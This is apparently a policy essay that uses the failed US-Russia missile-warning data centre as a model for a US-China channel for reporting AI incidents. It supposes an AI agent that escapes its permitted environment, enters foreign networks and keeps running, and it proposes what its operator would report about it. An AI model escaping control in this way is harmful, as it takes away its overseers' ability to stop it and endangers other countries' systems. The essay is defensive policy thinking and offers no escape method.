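In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket off Norway that resembled a submarine-launched American missile, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. The rocket had been launched to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

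In June 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up the Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work in the same building around the clock. Each side would share information from its own satellites and radars about launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, after processing the data to protect secrets about its sensors. Neither country would have to give the other a missile or explain how its missiles worked.

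In late 1999 the American and Russian governments feared that computers would misread the year 2000 and produce false warnings, so Russian officers joined Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado for a few weeks around New Year. The planned permanent centre never opened, as the two countries argued over taxes on American equipment and liability for accidents, and their relations worsened over missile defence. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised again in 2009 to open it, but it still did not open.

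The legal disputes look small enough to solve, so the failure probably also reflects the low priority both governments gave the centre. The Colorado centre faced a fixed deadline and a danger that both sides took seriously. This suggests that the United States and China should agree on staff, costs and legal responsibility before an AI incident, or at least start with a temporary centre that needs fewer permanent commitments.

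A similar centre for AI incidents could exchange warnings without sharing a model or a usable exploit.

| Missile data the centre would have shared | Possible equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Time and area of launch | When the agent left its permitted environment, and which data centre it was using |
| General class of missile | The type of task and the model's general abilities |
| Direction and expected area of impact | The networks it entered or tried to enter |
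| Expected time of impact | Whether it was still running and what it might do next |

The comparison is limited because both countries could detect a large missile launch with their own sensors, while only the agent's operator might have a full record of what the agent did. The victim could still check part of the operator's report. Suppose China found signs of the agent on 12 computers before Washington sent a list of 30. If all 12 were on the list, China would have some reason to trust the rest, but if three were missing, it would have reason to keep searching and ask why.

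Rivals have also used simpler channels. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to send warnings about serious cyber incidents through centres that already handled nuclear notifications. The Obama administration used this link in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The message got through, but the two governments still disagreed about what Russia had done. Washington and Beijing could test their own channel by sending a practice report about a fictional AI agent at an unannounced time and measuring how long it took to reach someone who could order the agent stopped.
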